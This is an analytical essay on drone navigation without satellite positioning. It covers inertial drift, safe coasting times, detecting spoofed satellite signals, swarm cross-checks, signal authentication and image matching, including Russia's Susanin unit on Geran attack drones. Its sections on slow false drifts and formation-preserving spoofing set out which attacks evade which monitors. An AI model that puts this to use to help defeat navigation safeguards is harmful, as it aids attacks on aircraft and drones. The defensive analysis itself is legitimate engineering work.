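The last figure assumes a drift of one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour, which the textbook *Strapdown Inertial Navigation Technology, 2nd Edition* calls typical of commercial aircraft. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (Wheeler, Chamoun and colleagues, 2022) connects this rate to an FAA rule for many ocean routes, which requires an aircraft to stay within 10 nautical miles of its computed position with 95 per cent confidence. Over a ten-hour flight, that allows a drift of one nautical mile an hour. One nautical mile is 0.016 degrees of the Earth's circumference,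 so the gyroscope must drift by no more than about 0.01 degrees an hour. An airliner covers 1,000 kilometres in little more than an hour and would be about 2 kilometres off. The slower drone takes five times as long to cover that distance, so the same unit has five times as long to drift.

Many drones cannot carry such a unit. High-grade sensors use ring-laser or fibre-optic gyroscopes, which are too expensive, heavy and large for many platforms, according to *Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment* (García Samartín, Ferrero Micó and colleagues, 2026). Smaller tactical-grade units drift by less than one degree an hour but must still be combined with other sensors. Quantum inertial sensors, which measure motion with cold atoms, could drift much less, but the Belfer Center estimates that they are five to ten years from regular use on small platforms.

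Cheap drones do better than the table suggests if the autopilot also measures airspeed and magnetic heading, because an airspeed reading stops the speed error from growing. *GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) reports an inertial error of 4 per cent of the distance flown for an autopilot of this kind, which would be 40 kilometres over a 1,000-kilometre flight. The percentage depends on the wind, since an unmeasured wind of 2 metres per second is enough to cause a 4 per cent error in a drone flying at 50 metres per second.

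### Correcting the drift without satellites

Any measurement tied to a fixed place or to the sky can correct the drift. Terrain matching works poorly over flat country and not at all over the sea. Train García and colleagues add that very rugged ground causes trouble, because radar echoes arrive by several paths and the measured heights no longer match the stored map. Turbulence and hard manoeuvres also distort the height profile. The software searches only near the estimated position, so the first match must come before the drift exceeds the search area.

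Magnetic navigation compares the measured field with a map of the small variations caused by rocks in the Earth's crust. It works over water and in cloud, but the drone's metal and electric motors disturb the sensor, and no detailed global map is publicly available. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) works with a map error of about 20 nanotesla that persists over some 700 metres of flight. Averaging readings within that distance would not remove the error, because they are all wrong in the same direction. A reading may also fit several places on the map. *Forward-Backward Map Matching for Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation* (2026) therefore tests a threshold that flags stretches with large position errors, but so far only in simulation.

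Star sightings give a very accurate orientation in space. Converting that to a position on Earth also requires the direction of down, which usually comes from the accelerometers. An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity tilts the estimated vertical by 0.057 degrees and shifts the calculated position by more than 6 kilometres. The calculation also requires the time, because the Earth's surface at the equator turns by about 460 metres every second. If a spoofed satellite signal set the clock, the position calculated from the stars will also be wrong. Clouds block the stars, and star trackers that are small enough for drones and also work in daylight are only now emerging.

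A sun sensor is simpler but supplies only the heading. *Resilient Navigation Alternatives for GNSS-Denied Environments*, by de Frutos Carro, Train Garcia and colleagues, reports tests in which a sun sensor differed from a satellite-based compass by less than 2 degrees on average. The sensor fails at night and under cloud, and works poorly near sunrise and sunset.

Ground radio navigation uses signals from mobile-phone masts, television transmitters or dedicated beacons. A receiver that measures distance by signal travel time is wrong by 300 metres for every microsecond of clock error. Transmitters are scarce at sea, and an enemy can jam or destroy them. A jammer that covers both these frequencies and the satellite bands can disable ground radio and satellite navigation together.

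### Flight trials in 2025 and 2026

Vendors measured most of the recent results themselves. Q-CTRL, an Australian quantum-technology company, flew its magnetic navigation system at 3,600 and 19,000 feet. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025) claims that the system outperformed an inertial system one class above navigation grade. Satellite receivers recorded the true track but were not used for navigation. Q-CTRL says that it chose the sites for convenience and that the routes crossed both weak and strong magnetic features. The company therefore probably did not pick unusually favourable ground, but it did calculate the errors of a system it had built.

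Train García and most of her co-authors work for UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía, the Spanish company whose autopilot they describe. They report an average error of 239 metres over 187 kilometres with terrain matching, but they obtained this figure by running recorded flight data through a simulator. They conclude that drift stays below 0.1 per cent of the distance, although 239 metres is 0.13 per cent. A percentage is also a poor measure here because terrain matching repeatedly corrects the position, so the error need not grow with distance. A longer route therefore makes the percentage look better.

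The same company flew a 10-kilogram drone at Jammertest 2025, an event in Norway where the organisers broadcast real interference. After five minutes of jamming, the transmitters sent a false, stationary position. The autopilot raised an alarm, rejected the satellite data and stayed on its route by matching camera images. Because the interference came from outside the company, this is stronger evidence than a test in its own laboratory, but the paper gives no position error for the flight.

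The most independent comparison comes from a competition. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a small, low-flying drone that corrected its drift using stored terrain heights and won the Fully Autonomous Flight Challenge run by SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency. The drone beat the other entrants on a kilometre-scale course, but this is little evidence of how it would perform over several hours above unfamiliar terrain.

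Outsiders can check inertial drift using open flight data. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control* reuses data from two survey flights near Ottawa, a 64-minute flight in 2020 and a 73-minute flight in 2022. At the start of the test periods, the aircraft's navigation-grade inertial position was off by 92 metres to 2.2 kilometres. A drift rate such as one nautical mile an hour is therefore a guide to a class of equipment, and the error on a single flight can be much smaller or larger.

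### Learned inertial odometry

Learned inertial odometry is meant to get more accurate position estimates from cheap sensors. A neural network uses a short stretch of sensor readings to predict how far or how fast the vehicle moved. A Kalman filter treats this prediction as a measurement and uses it to correct the drift. In *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026), the network predicts a drone's displacement from half a second of gyroscope readings and estimated rotor thrust, and the filter applies a correction 20 times a second. This can work because drones of a given type respond consistently to thrust and rotation.

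The gains vary by platform. *MosaicIMU* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error 40 per cent below that of the best earlier learned method across vehicles, pedestrians, four-legged robots and drones. For drones alone, the error fell by 9 per cent, from 1.29 to 1.17 metres. *GNIO* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60 per cent reduction in error on OxIOD, a dataset of people carrying smartphones, but walking has a regular step pattern that drone flight lacks.

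Accuracy drops when the motion differs from the training data. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen tested an earlier method on a public dataset of fast drone flights. Its average position error was 0.93 metres on the trajectories used in training and 9.0 metres on new ones. Their own version reduced the error on new trajectories to 6.5 metres but increased it to 1.4 metres on the training ones.

In another test they rotated recorded flights by 90 degrees, as if the drone had flown the same track facing east instead of north. The earlier network's velocity error rose from 0.34 to 5.8 metres per second, although the physics had not changed, because the network had fitted the compass directions of the training tracks. If the filter accepted such an error and the error stayed in one direction, the drone would be about 350 metres off after a minute, compared with about 40 metres for industrial-grade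 sensors without any network. Expressing the motion relative to the drone's own body removed this weakness, but neither method worked well on new race tracks after training on only six flights.

Zou and colleagues handle unfamiliar motion by continuing to train a small part of the network during use, which cut the error on their own recordings from 42.6 to 7.6 metres. This training compares the network's output with a reference velocity, which on a drone would probably come from the satellite receiver. The training would therefore have to happen before the outage, and a spoofed signal could corrupt it.

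The published tests also differ greatly from a long outdoor flight. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen warn that the datasets behind their best results came from indoor flights without wind. *BLENDS* (2026) used outdoor flights in the Ramon Crater in Israel, but withheld satellite positions for only ten seconds at a time. A ten-minute outage is 60 times as long and makes the uncorrected error from gyroscope drift 216,000 times as large. An assessor should therefore give a learned component credit only for the vehicle, manoeuvres and outage lengths it has been tested on.

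### The longest safe coasting time

*Towards Resilient UAV* (Yoon, Wan and colleagues, 2019) defines an "escape time" during which the error of a drone flying on inertial sensors stays within a tolerable range with high probability. The paper derives a lower bound for this time and tests it in simulation. In civil aviation, the UK CAA's *AMC8 NCC.OP.116 Performance-based navigation* similarly tells operators on certain routes to respect the time limit declared for their inertial system.

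To calculate how long the backup stays accurate, the assessor sets the permitted position error, for example half the width of the drone's permitted flight corridor, and subtracts the error already present when the satellite signal fails. The sensor grade then determines how long the backup takes to drift by the remaining amount. The figures below use VectorNav's full formula, including noise, except the entry for navigation grade and 10 kilometres, which uses a drift rate of one nautical mile an hour.

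| Grade | Permitted error 100 m | Permitted error 1 km | Permitted error 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 34 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Industrial | 1.4 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Tactical | 3.3 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Navigation | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |

For the three cheaper grades, accepting ten times the error only slightly more than doubles the safe time, so relaxing the accuracy requirement does little to compensate for a poor sensor.

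These times are upper estimates. VectorNav notes that the gyroscope bias remaining when the signal is lost is typically five to ten times the stability figure on the data sheet. For a tactical unit and a permitted error of 1 kilometre, this larger bias cuts the time from 7.5 minutes to between four and five. A tilt of 0.05 degrees when the signal is lost can act like an extra accelerometer bias of nearly one thousandth of gravity, which would shorten the time further. After spoofing, the time starts at the last trustworthy satellite position, which may be well before the alarm.

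A drone with a tactical-grade unit flying at 50 metres per second takes almost 17 minutes to cross the area covered by a jammer with a range of 25 kilometres. Even with the data-sheet values, its error at the far side is about 9 kilometres. If the permitted error is 1 kilometre, the drone needs a correction within 22 kilometres with the data-sheet values, or within 11 to 14 kilometres with the more realistic bias.

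The UK CAA lets operators extend the inertial time limit by updating the position, provided they work out beforehand, using typical winds, where updates are possible and where they no longer are. For the drone, this means marking on the route every stretch of sea or flat land where terrain matching will not work. The software must also use each update to correct the speed as well as the position. After seven and a half minutes the tactical unit's speed is wrong by about 6 metres per second, so if the software corrects only the position, the position error will exceed 1 kilometre again in less than three minutes. A well-designed Kalman filter corrects both, because it tracks how the errors in position, speed and attitude are related.

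## Setting a cross-check that detects a false satellite position

A spoofed drone starts coasting only after its software rejects the satellite position, so the cross-check determines how far off the drone already is by then.

### Why satellites that agree can all be wrong

A receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the travel time of the signal. It has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs four satellites. Any additional satellite provides a check, because its measured distance should match its distance from the computed position. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, automates this comparison. With five satellites it can detect that one is wrong, and with six it can identify the faulty one and exclude it. An altimeter can replace one of the satellites.

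RAIM is good at detecting a single faulty satellite. Suppose a receiver tracks eight satellites and a clock fault makes one distance 300 metres too long. No single position fits all eight distances, and the mismatch reveals the fault. But suppose a transmitter imitates all eight satellites as they would appear from a point 500 metres east of the drone. Every distance changes, but they fit that false position as well as genuine distances fit the true one. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025), a paper by engineers at the avionics manufacturer, confirms that RAIM cannot detect false signals that agree with one another. Adding satellites helps only if the spoofer does not imitate those too.

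Inertial sensors independently measure how the drone has moved since the last satellite measurement. If the satellite position jumps 500 metres in a second while the accelerometers register steady flight, one of the two is wrong. In a tightly coupled system, the filter compares the measured and predicted distance to each satellite. Honeywell's software then repeats the test, leaving out a different satellite each time. If a discrepancy remains whichever satellite it omits, several signals must be wrong, which points to spoofing.

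A discrepancy between the satellite and inertial data does not show which is wrong. *Kalman Filter Innovation-Based Optimal Integrity Monitoring Against Unknown Bias in Time Updates* (Nam, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to detect a faulty inertial sensor using correct satellite signals. A drone that rejects the satellite position after every alarm would rely completely on its inertial sensors even when a broken gyroscope caused the alarm.

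### From an innovation to an alarm

Whether an innovation of 6 metres is suspicious depends on how large innovations normally are. The normalised squared innovation takes this into account:

q = ν² / S

Here ν is the innovation and S is its variance, the sum of the squared typical errors of the prediction and the measurement. With the errors of 4 and 3 metres used earlier, S is 25 and an innovation of 6 metres gives q = 1.44. For several measurements, the formula becomes q = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where S is a matrix that also describes how the errors are related. If the errors are unrelated, q is the sum of the separate ratios. An innovation of 6 metres east and 3 metres north, each with a standard deviation of 5 metres, gives 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.8.

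If there is no fault and the errors are normally distributed, q follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per measurement. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and reads the threshold from that distribution.

Suppose the drone runs one test a second for five hours, and the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm during the flight. That makes 18,000 tests, so each may give a false alarm with a probability of about 0.01 / 18,000, or one in 1.8 million. For a single measurement the threshold is q = 25, which means five standard deviations, or 25 metres if the standard deviation is 5 metres. For two measurements it rises to 28.8 and for three to 31.9.

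A false jump of 25 metres would have a 50 per cent chance of raising an alarm at the first test. The jump has to be about 40 metres for that chance to reach 99.9 per cent. Nam and colleagues judge a monitor by its integrity risk, the probability that the position error exceeds a permitted limit without an alarm. An assessor needs this figure as well as the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero.

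The threshold also depends on a correct value for S. If the true standard deviation is 10 metres instead of 5, the 25-metre limit will produce a false alarm about every 80 seconds. Operators would probably respond by raising the limit or switching the check off. If the designer sets S too high, the check misses larger errors, and the mistake is hard to notice because there are few false alarms.

### A drift that stays below the threshold

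A limit on single innovations works against jumps but can miss a slow drift. For example, a simple filter might correct a tenth of each discrepancy once a second, with innovations that again have a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the satellite position drifts away from the true one at 0.1 metres per second, the estimate barely follows at first, so the discrepancy grows. When it reaches 1 metre, the filter corrects 0.1 metres every second, which matches the drift. From then on the innovation averages 1 metre and the estimate follows the false position. After an hour the estimate is about 360 metres off, and the chance that the 25-metre limit has raised an alarm is about 0.3 per cent.

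Averaging the innovations reveals the drift, because random errors largely cancel while the drift always pushes in the same direction. The average of 600 independent innovations, collected over ten minutes, has a standard deviation of 5 / √600 = 0.2 metres. Testing every ten minutes gives only 30 tests in five hours, so a threshold of 3.6 standard deviations, or 0.73 metres, keeps the chance of any false alarm in that time at 1 per cent. The drift shifts the average by 1 metre, so a test detects it about 90 per cent of the time. By the time the test detects the drift, the estimate has moved about 60 metres.

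Slower drifts take longer to detect and do more damage in the meantime:

| False drift | Average innovation | Averaging time for 90% detection | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 2 m | 3 minutes | 30 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 1 m | 10 minutes | 60 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.5 m | 34 minutes | 100 m |

These times apply when the drift begins at the start of an averaging period. If it begins in the middle of one, detection can take almost twice as long.

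The average has to keep the sign of each innovation. The sum of 600 normalised squared innovations is about 600, with a standard deviation of 35, and the drift raises it by only 24. A sum of squares is better at detecting extra noise than at detecting a small, steady offset.

The example assumes less inertial drift than is realistic. Over ten minutes, the satellite corrections move the estimate 60 metres away from a purely inertial track, so averaging the innovations amounts to comparing the two tracks. With the assumed noise, the inertial track drifts by only about 12 metres in that time. VectorNav gives 100 metres for a navigation-grade unit and 2 kilometres for a tactical one, so neither could reliably detect a 60-metre displacement this way.

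The simple filter also corrects only position. A full Kalman filter estimates speed and sensor biases too, and can gradually adjust its speed estimate to match a steady false drift. The innovation then shrinks towards zero, so averaging has to detect the drift early. The calculation also treats the innovations as independent, but satellite errors caused by reflections can last for tens of seconds. A designer should therefore check the threshold against recordings of flights without interference.

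### Detecting the spoofer's tracking errors

To take over a receiver without a visible jump, a spoofer first has to match the genuine signals at the drone's antenna. This requires knowing where the antenna is, and any error in the spoofer's estimate adds noise to the false signals. Inertial sensors can help expose this noise even when the false position drifts too slowly to detect.

The method needs very precise satellite measurements because turbulence can move an aircraft by centimetres at a time. The inertial sensors register these movements, and the spoofer has to reproduce them to avoid detection. Most receivers can measure the phase of the radio wave as well as the arrival time of the code it carries. The phase shows changes in distance to within millimetres, though it does not give the full distance directly.

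Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues (2017), in *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position*, calculated how well this works for a Boeing 747 on final approach. Their monitor adds up the normalised squared innovations and raises an alarm when the total passes a chi-squared threshold. They assumed a spoofer who knows the error models of the aircraft's navigation system, tracks the aircraft without delay and chooses the false signals most likely to cause an undetected altitude error of more than 10 metres.

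If the spoofer's tracking was perfect, the risk grew with the length of the attack. It stayed below one in 10 million for attacks shorter than 135 seconds but reached about six in a million at 140 seconds. With a tracking error of more than 4 millimetres, the risk stayed below one in a billion for every simulated attack length. Part of the reason is that the autopilot reacts to the false altitude and moves the aircraft. The inertial sensors register this movement, so the false signals have to include it too.

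This is a strong result for an airliner with navigation-grade sensors and a reference station on the ground, but it comes from simulation. Limited computing power restricted Tanıl and colleagues to 20 random samples of the tracking error for each case, which is not many for a claim of one in a billion. They also assumed that the monitor started before the attack or at the same moment.

A later monitor from the Illinois group tests for the extra noise in one direction at a time, for example vertically. The designers proved that, under their assumptions, this is the most sensitive test for a given false-alarm rate, and it works without knowing the size of the tracking error. They simulated an airliner at 40,000 feet with two satellite measurements a second. For tracking errors of 10 centimetres, the chance of missing the attack became negligible within a minute, even when each error persisted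 for about 40 seconds. Persistent errors took longer to detect than errors that changed with every measurement.

Sensor grade made little difference. With tracking errors of 10 centimetres, an automotive-grade unit did almost as well as a navigation-grade one, although its gyroscope was 2,000 times less stable. Over less than a minute, accelerometer noise matters more than gyroscope drift, and the automotive unit's accelerometer noise was only about 13 times higher. A hypothetical unit with 100 times the automotive unit's accelerometer noise did worse. A cheap unit may therefore be good enough to detect spoofing but far too poor to navigate with afterwards.

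The Illinois group concluded that inertial checks are much less vulnerable to slow drifts than many people thought, provided the false signals contain measurable tracking errors and the receiver supplies precise phase data without interruption. If jamming precedes the false signals, the filter has no recent satellite measurement, and its prediction becomes less certain the longer the outage lasts. A false position within that uncertainty will not look like a jump when the signals return.

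There is also evidence from real sensors. For *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), Clements, Yoder and Humphreys recorded satellite and inertial data from a car in Austin, Texas, including on streets between tall buildings, then added artificial worst-case attacks to the recordings. Bumps in the road served the same purpose as turbulence does for aircraft. Their test, which sums phase discrepancies over two seconds, detected the attacks within two seconds. They evaluated it with both a consumer-grade and an industrial-grade inertial unit. They report that an earlier test based on computed positions took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the error was 75 metres, and that another, with low-cost sensors, took three minutes.

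Clements and colleagues set their thresholds from data recorded without spoofing, because reflections between buildings distort the theoretical distribution. Their method also needs a nearby reference receiver, which would be hard to provide for a drone several hundred kilometres from its launch point.

### Honeywell's simulations under DO-384

Honeywell's tests show what a commercial system can currently claim. DO-384 is a minimum performance standard for inertial systems that use satellite positioning, issued in 2020 by RTCA, a US organisation that writes standards for aircraft electronics. As *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* describes it, the standard's Appendix Q prescribes a simulated flight with these stages:

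1. The aircraft takes off, manoeuvres, and then flies straight and level for at least an hour with genuine signals.
2. The satellite signals disappear for 1 to 10 seconds.
3. False signals replace them for 5 to 60 minutes.
4. The signals disappear again for 1 to 10 seconds.
5. Genuine signals return, and the system has up to 60 minutes to recover.

The false track can differ from the true one by a sudden change in position, speed or acceleration. Honeywell scored each run on whether its software detected the false signals, kept the navigation output within its stated error bounds, and recovered afterwards. The simulations covered 380 places across the northern hemisphere and used the error characteristics of the AH-2000, a small inertial unit for aircraft.

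| Change in the false track | Result |
|---|---|
| Position jump | Met the 99% requirement for jumps above 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) |
| Speed jump | Met the 99% requirement at about 50 m/s |
| Gradual acceleration | 93% success, below the 99% requirement |

For gradual acceleration, the outcome depended on how much of the false period the acceleration took up. The most favourable setting reached 99.6 per cent, but the standard requires a claim to hold for the least favourable setting. Honeywell therefore makes no claim for this case and says the software needs improvement or a second monitor.

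Even the two successes leave a large gap for the drone in this example. A jump of 500 metres and a false drift of 5 metres per second are both outside the validated range, and the drift would put the drone 18 kilometres off in an hour. Honeywell found that some smaller speed jumps are detectable, depending on their size, direction and timing, but an operator cannot rely on this.

Several differences explain the contrast with the Illinois results, where millimetres of tracking error were enough. Honeywell's software uses only the distances from code arrival times, which are accurate to metres, and leaves out the phase. The prescribed outage also interrupts the signal just before the false track begins. And the false track copies the true one apart from the chosen offset, so it contains no tracking errors to detect. This last difference makes the DO-384 test harsher than real spoofing, but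 the test is easier in other ways, since the flight is straight and level and the outages are short. Honeywell calls outages of 1 to 10 seconds unrealistic and also tried longer ones. It reports that the software could generally still detect the false signals, but that this depended heavily on the assumed quality of the sensors.

All these figures come from the manufacturer's own simulations. They don't show how the unit performs in a real aircraft, where the structure bends between the antenna and the inertial sensors.

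### False data that fit the model

Every innovation test compares the data with a model of the vehicle and its sensors. If false data produce innovations that are statistically the same as genuine ones, no threshold or averaging time can separate them. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, cite a proof by Khazraei and colleagues that a stealthy attack on satellite positioning can push a single vehicle arbitrarily far off course. They also cite Murguia and Ruths, who calculated bounds on the harm an undetected attacker can do to linear systems.

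The proof is consistent with the Illinois results, which showed that the risk rises with time when the spoofer's tracking is perfect. Over a short period, the undetected error can be no larger than plausible inertial drift. But if the filter accepts that error, the next period starts from the displaced position, and the errors add up. The useful specification is therefore the largest error that could go undetected after a given time. An independent position, for example from terrain matching, stops the accumulation because it is not calculated from the filter's last estimate.

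By the time an alarm comes, the filter has already used false measurements, so its estimates of position, speed, attitude and sensor biases may be wrong. If the drone only switches off the satellite input, it will continue navigating from these estimates.

The later Illinois design deals with this by running several inertial-only tracks alongside the main filter. Each track starts from the filter's estimate at a different moment and receives no satellite corrections afterwards. The software compares each track with the main estimate, which also catches sudden jumps that the noise test would be too slow to detect. After an alarm, the drone can return to an estimate from a period that ended without an alarm and continue from there on inertial data alone. Each period has to be long enough for the noise test to work, or an undetected attack might already have corrupted the older estimate.

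The time since the saved estimate counts towards the safe coasting time, so detection must take up only a small part of it.

### Drones that check one another

A group of drones can compare their satellite positions with the distances they measure between themselves by radio. If one drone's satellite position is false, it no longer matches the measured distances. But if false signals move every reported position 100 metres east, the distances between those positions stay the same, and the check does not detect the error. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more drones does not help.

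Park and Yoo tested this in simulation. A published method that checks the formation's geometry flagged a slow common drift in only 1.7 per cent of cases, less than its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The drift also stayed below the built-in limit of ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot they ran in the simulation. But when Park and Yoo later ran their own monitor on the recorded innovation sequences, it detected the drift in all 20 runs at each speed from 2 to 20 centimetres per second. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, though ten runs are too few to establish a reliable rate.

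To find its position after an alarm, the group needs some drones to have an absolute reference that is independent of satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The other drones can then calculate their positions from the measured distances. In the simulations, this reduced the median error to 0.39 metres while the satellite positions were about 10 metres off.

The references have errors of their own. Park and Yoo derived the slowest common drift that their detector can find when the reference drifts in the same direction:

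v = 2γ / (1 − a)

Here γ is the largest drift rate of the reference, and a is the fraction of the observation period that passes before the attack begins. If the reference drifts by 1 centimetre per second and the attack begins a quarter of the way through, v is 2.7 centimetres per second. Measurement noise added about 1.3 centimetres per second in the simulations, for a total of 4. The formula applies to this detector and a steady drift, and other attacks can remain hidden for longer. Shared errors are again the main weakness. When 10 per cent of the reference errors had a common cause, detection fell from 100 to 17 per cent.

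Their follow-up, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026), shows that a group can sometimes detect a common shift without such references. A real satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, so its signal reaches the group as an almost flat wave. The wave from a spoofing transmitter 5 kilometres away is more curved, so it travels up to 20 centimetres farther than a flat wave would to reach a drone 45 metres from the centre of the group. The transmitter cannot remove this difference by changing its timing, because any delay affects all the drones equally.

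In simulations with 16 drones, the test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods in straight flight. When the formation turned and the receivers measured frequency shifts precisely, it detected the attack in every period. The drones must exchange their raw satellite measurements and know the shape of their formation to within about 10 centimetres. The test becomes weaker with distance from the transmitter, and a single drone cannot use it.

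### Authenticated satellite signals

Authentication tests whether a signal's data came from the satellite, while an inertial cross-check tests whether the resulting position is plausible. Military satellite signals, unlike ordinary civil ones, use secret codes that outsiders cannot generate.

Galileo now authenticates the navigation message on its open signal through a service called OSNMA, which became operational in July 2025. A satellite sends its orbit and clock data with a short code computed from a secret key, and later reveals the key so that the receiver can check the code. A forger cannot compute a valid code before the key is public, and a code sent after that is too late to be accepted. The receiver must therefore know the time to within some tens of seconds from another source. If a drone takes its clock from the signal it is trying to authenticate, the check is no longer independent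 of that signal.

Regular civil GPS signals have no equivalent authentication. The United States launched the NTS-3 test satellite in August 2025 with an experimental authentication scheme called Chimera. A receiver that combines authenticated Galileo data with unauthenticated GPS data is still vulnerable to false GPS signals unless its software prioritizes Galileo when the two disagree.

OSNMA protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute distance. If someone records genuine signals and retransmits them with a delay, the message still passes authentication but the distances are wrong. Secret military codes do not rule out such a replay either. Authentication also cannot stop jamming, which leaves the receiver with nothing to authenticate. The software must then decide whether to coast or to accept unauthenticated signals, and accepting them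 would remove the protection when interference is most likely.

Hardware can be another obstacle. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, found that many Android phones give software only partial or no access to the navigation message, so an app cannot carry out the check. A drone with a similar receiver chip would have the same problem unless the chip verifies the codes itself and reports the result. Replayed signals can still be detected by a jump in position or clock time when the receiver switches to them. A drone with authentication therefore still needs the inertial cross-check, as well as a clock that stays accurate for a while without satellites.

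## Judging navigation by learned image matching

Radio interference does not affect a camera, so a drone that has lost or rejected its satellite position can use one to limit its drift. The drone can use the images to measure how far it has moved or to recognise where it is, but only recognising the place gives a position on the map.

### Visual odometry and image matching

Visual odometry measures movement by finding distinctive points in one camera frame, finding them again in the next, and calculating how the camera must have moved in between. It adds these movements up from a known starting point, as inertial navigation does, so small errors accumulate.

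A single camera measures angles, so visual odometry also needs the drone's height to calculate its speed. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second, 500 metres above the ground, but the software assumes a height of 550 metres, it computes a speed of 55 metres per second, and after a minute the position is wrong by 300 metres. The software can also mistake a one-degree tilt of the camera for about 9 metres of movement if no gyroscope registers the tilt. Visual odometry on such a drone therefore depends on the altimeter and the gyroscopes.

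Visual odometry drift varies widely. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* gives figures for the drone that won the German competition. Its typical error was 53 metres on a 1,256-metre flight through forest, about 4 per cent of the distance, and 8 metres on another forest flight of 1,371 metres. The drift rose sharply when the dampers protecting the camera and inertial sensors from vibration failed.

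In *OrthoTrack*, Dhaouadi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested DROID-SLAM, a learned visual odometry system, on computer-rendered flights over Berlin and on real drone footage. Its error was 0.34 metres on the rendered flights and 104 metres on the real ones, even after a correction that used the true track to set scale, position and direction. They attribute the failure to ground that looks almost flat from the air, which leaves the software too little information to judge distances.

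Image matching compares the camera's view with stored pictures whose coordinates are known. A correct match gives an absolute position and removes the drift that has built up since the last match. Many systems use visual odometry or inertial sensors between matches.

### How a network compares two pictures

The oldest method slides the drone's picture across the map and compares the two pixel by pixel. Shadows, seasons and a different viewing angle change many pixels even when the place is the same. A learned network instead turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a descriptor. Engineers train the network on drone and satellite pictures until pictures of the same place give similar descriptors and pictures of different places give dissimilar ones.

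Real descriptors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. Suppose the drone's picture becomes (0.80, 0.60), and two places on the map become (0.60, 0.80) and (0.96, 0.28). Multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products gives a similarity score with a maximum of 1:

First place: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96

Second place: 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 = 0.94

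The software picks the place with the highest matching score, even if the second-best place scores almost as high. Some place always has the highest score, so the software picks one even if the drone is over open sea and every candidate is wrong.

This search only narrows down the area. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) follows it with a detailed match between the drone's picture and the selected satellite image. In the system that Dhaouadi and colleagues built, a network pairs points in the drone's picture with points on an aerial photograph and gives each pair a confidence between 0 and 1. An elevation map supplies each point's height. The software then calculates the camera's position from the matched points and their heights.

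Some pairs will be wrong, so the software uses a procedure called RANSAC. It repeatedly draws a few pairs at random, calculates a camera position from each draw, and keeps the position that fits the largest number of other pairs.

### Image navigation on the Geran drones

Jamming gives both sides in the war in Ukraine a strong reason to adopt image matching. Centrum.cz's *Kyjev shání výrobce ruského modulu Susanin* cites an April 2026 Reuters report that Ukrainian electronic warfare neutralises almost half of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones on some nights.

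On 5 October 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, published details of a unit called Susanin on the Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone. HUR says Susanin compares images from an optical sensor with reference images loaded before launch, and that the new K5 version of the Geran-5 has a similar system. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, made the same claim about both drones. He says ordinary Google images are enough for basic orientation, and that Russia already used similar technology on its smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones. UNN's *How the Russians made their "Gerans" even more dangerous* reports that Ukrainian medium- and long-range drones also carry such systems.

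The identification comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, but Russian accounts agree with it. *БПЛА "Герань" получила систему навигации "Сусанин"* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, gives a similar description and attributes it to military channels. In September, 24tv.ua's *"Герань-5" научилась летать без GPS* had noted that nobody had officially confirmed the system on the new Geran-5 or shown that it was Susanin. HUR's wording, "a similar system", leaves open whether the Geran-5 uses Susanin.

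Much less is public about how well Susanin works. In its entry on the system, HUR asks readers for the manufacturer, country of origin and technical parameters, as Centrum.cz points out. None of these accounts gives a measured position error, a rate of false matches or a result in cloudy weather. It is also unclear whether Susanin uses a learned network. HUR calls it a correlation system, a term that also covers the older pixel-by-pixel method.

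### From one single channel to another

Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying by terrain images. That is true of the camera, but a drone in a jammed area may depend on that single channel for its absolute position. If it does, only the inertial prediction can reveal a false match.

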